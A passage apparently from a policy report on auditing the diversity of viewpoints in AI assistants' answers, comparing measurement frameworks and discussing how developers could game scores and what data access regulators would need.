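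Dragomir's framework has no single overall score, which avoids the averaging problem. Its individual indicators could still improve while the viewpoints in answers narrowed. For example, more local publishers might get licences and more answers might link to them, while a change in post-training made every answer recommend the same policy. Dragomir puts internal alignment work in the third tier, but anyone can observe some of its effects by asking a question many times. The framework recommends structured tests for this. If regulators recorded the positions in those answers as well as the sources, they could detect narrowing without seeing the training process.

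| Instrument | What it observes | How it could improve while answers narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Pluralism Index | Developers' documented practices | The developer publishes better documents and holds consultations |
| AI Information Map | Sources in answers | Answers cite more sources but recommend fewer policies |
| Dragomir's framework | Companies, contracts, interfaces and answers | Licensing and citations improve while post-training narrows recommendations |

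### What developers would do if scored

If regulators or large customers used such scores, developers would try to raise them, and the easiest methods would not always widen the range of views in the answers. Mushkani admits that a company could game the AI Pluralism Index by publishing documents that do not reflect what it does. A developer could raise a source index by adding links. It could raise a coverage score by ending every answer with a sentence that mentions all the views on the auditor's list, while recommending the same policy as before.

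Averaging can let a developer raise its composite score while its coverage of viewpoints gets worse. For example, if a score gives equal weight to documentation, source variety, accuracy and coverage of viewpoints, a developer that scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 has an average of 0.73. If it raises documentation to 1.0 and source variety to 0.9 while coverage falls to 0.2, the average rises to 0.75. Requiring a minimum of 0.4 for coverage would prevent the developer from presenting this change as progress.

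Developers could also train their models on the test questions. MJRC promises to publish its questions and coding rules so that others can check and repeat the work. Dragomir suggests that regulators keep some questions private where publishing them would help developers game the test. An auditor can do both by publishing half of the questions and holding back the rest. If a model's coverage rises from 0.4 to 0.8 on the published half but only to 0.45 on the private half, most of the improvement is specific to the published questions.

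Test questions are hard to keep private because auditors have to send them to the developer's servers. Using thousands of phrasings, as MJRC did, stops a developer from preparing for one exact wording. But a developer could easily recognise thousands of similar questions from a few accounts as a test, and would then have the questions. Auditors therefore need to spread their questions over many ordinary accounts and replace the questions often.

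Some responses to a score would benefit users, whatever the developer's motive. For example, a developer that expects an audit might broaden its assistant's answers on every disputed question.

### The access regulators would need

Regulators can do much of this work without a developer's help, but they would need permission to run large numbers of automated tests on the products the public uses. Testing only free versions, as MJRC did, leaves out what paying users see. Regulators would also need to know when a developer changes the model, since earlier scores may no longer describe the assistant people are using.

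Other information has to come from the companies, including the usage records needed to weight answers. To explain why a model's answers narrowed, a regulator would need the model's standing instructions, the guidelines for the people who rate its answers, and earlier versions of the model for comparison. EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but Dragomir points out that a summary cannot show how diverse the sources were.

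Some of this material is commercially sensitive. Dragomir proposes that regulators collect it confidentially and publish aggregate figures, such as the proportion of local publishers with licences, without revealing what any contract is worth. Small publishers might need public money to supply their data. Otherwise the evidence would come mainly from large companies, whose power the framework is meant to examine.

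Developers have little reason to disclose unflattering data if an index ignores missing items. The Media Pluralism Monitor's treatment of missing market figures is a better model. An AI index could give the worst score to any item that a developer withheld despite a legal duty to disclose it. But withholding data is not evidence that an assistant's answers are narrow, so the index should also show how much of each score comes from missing data.
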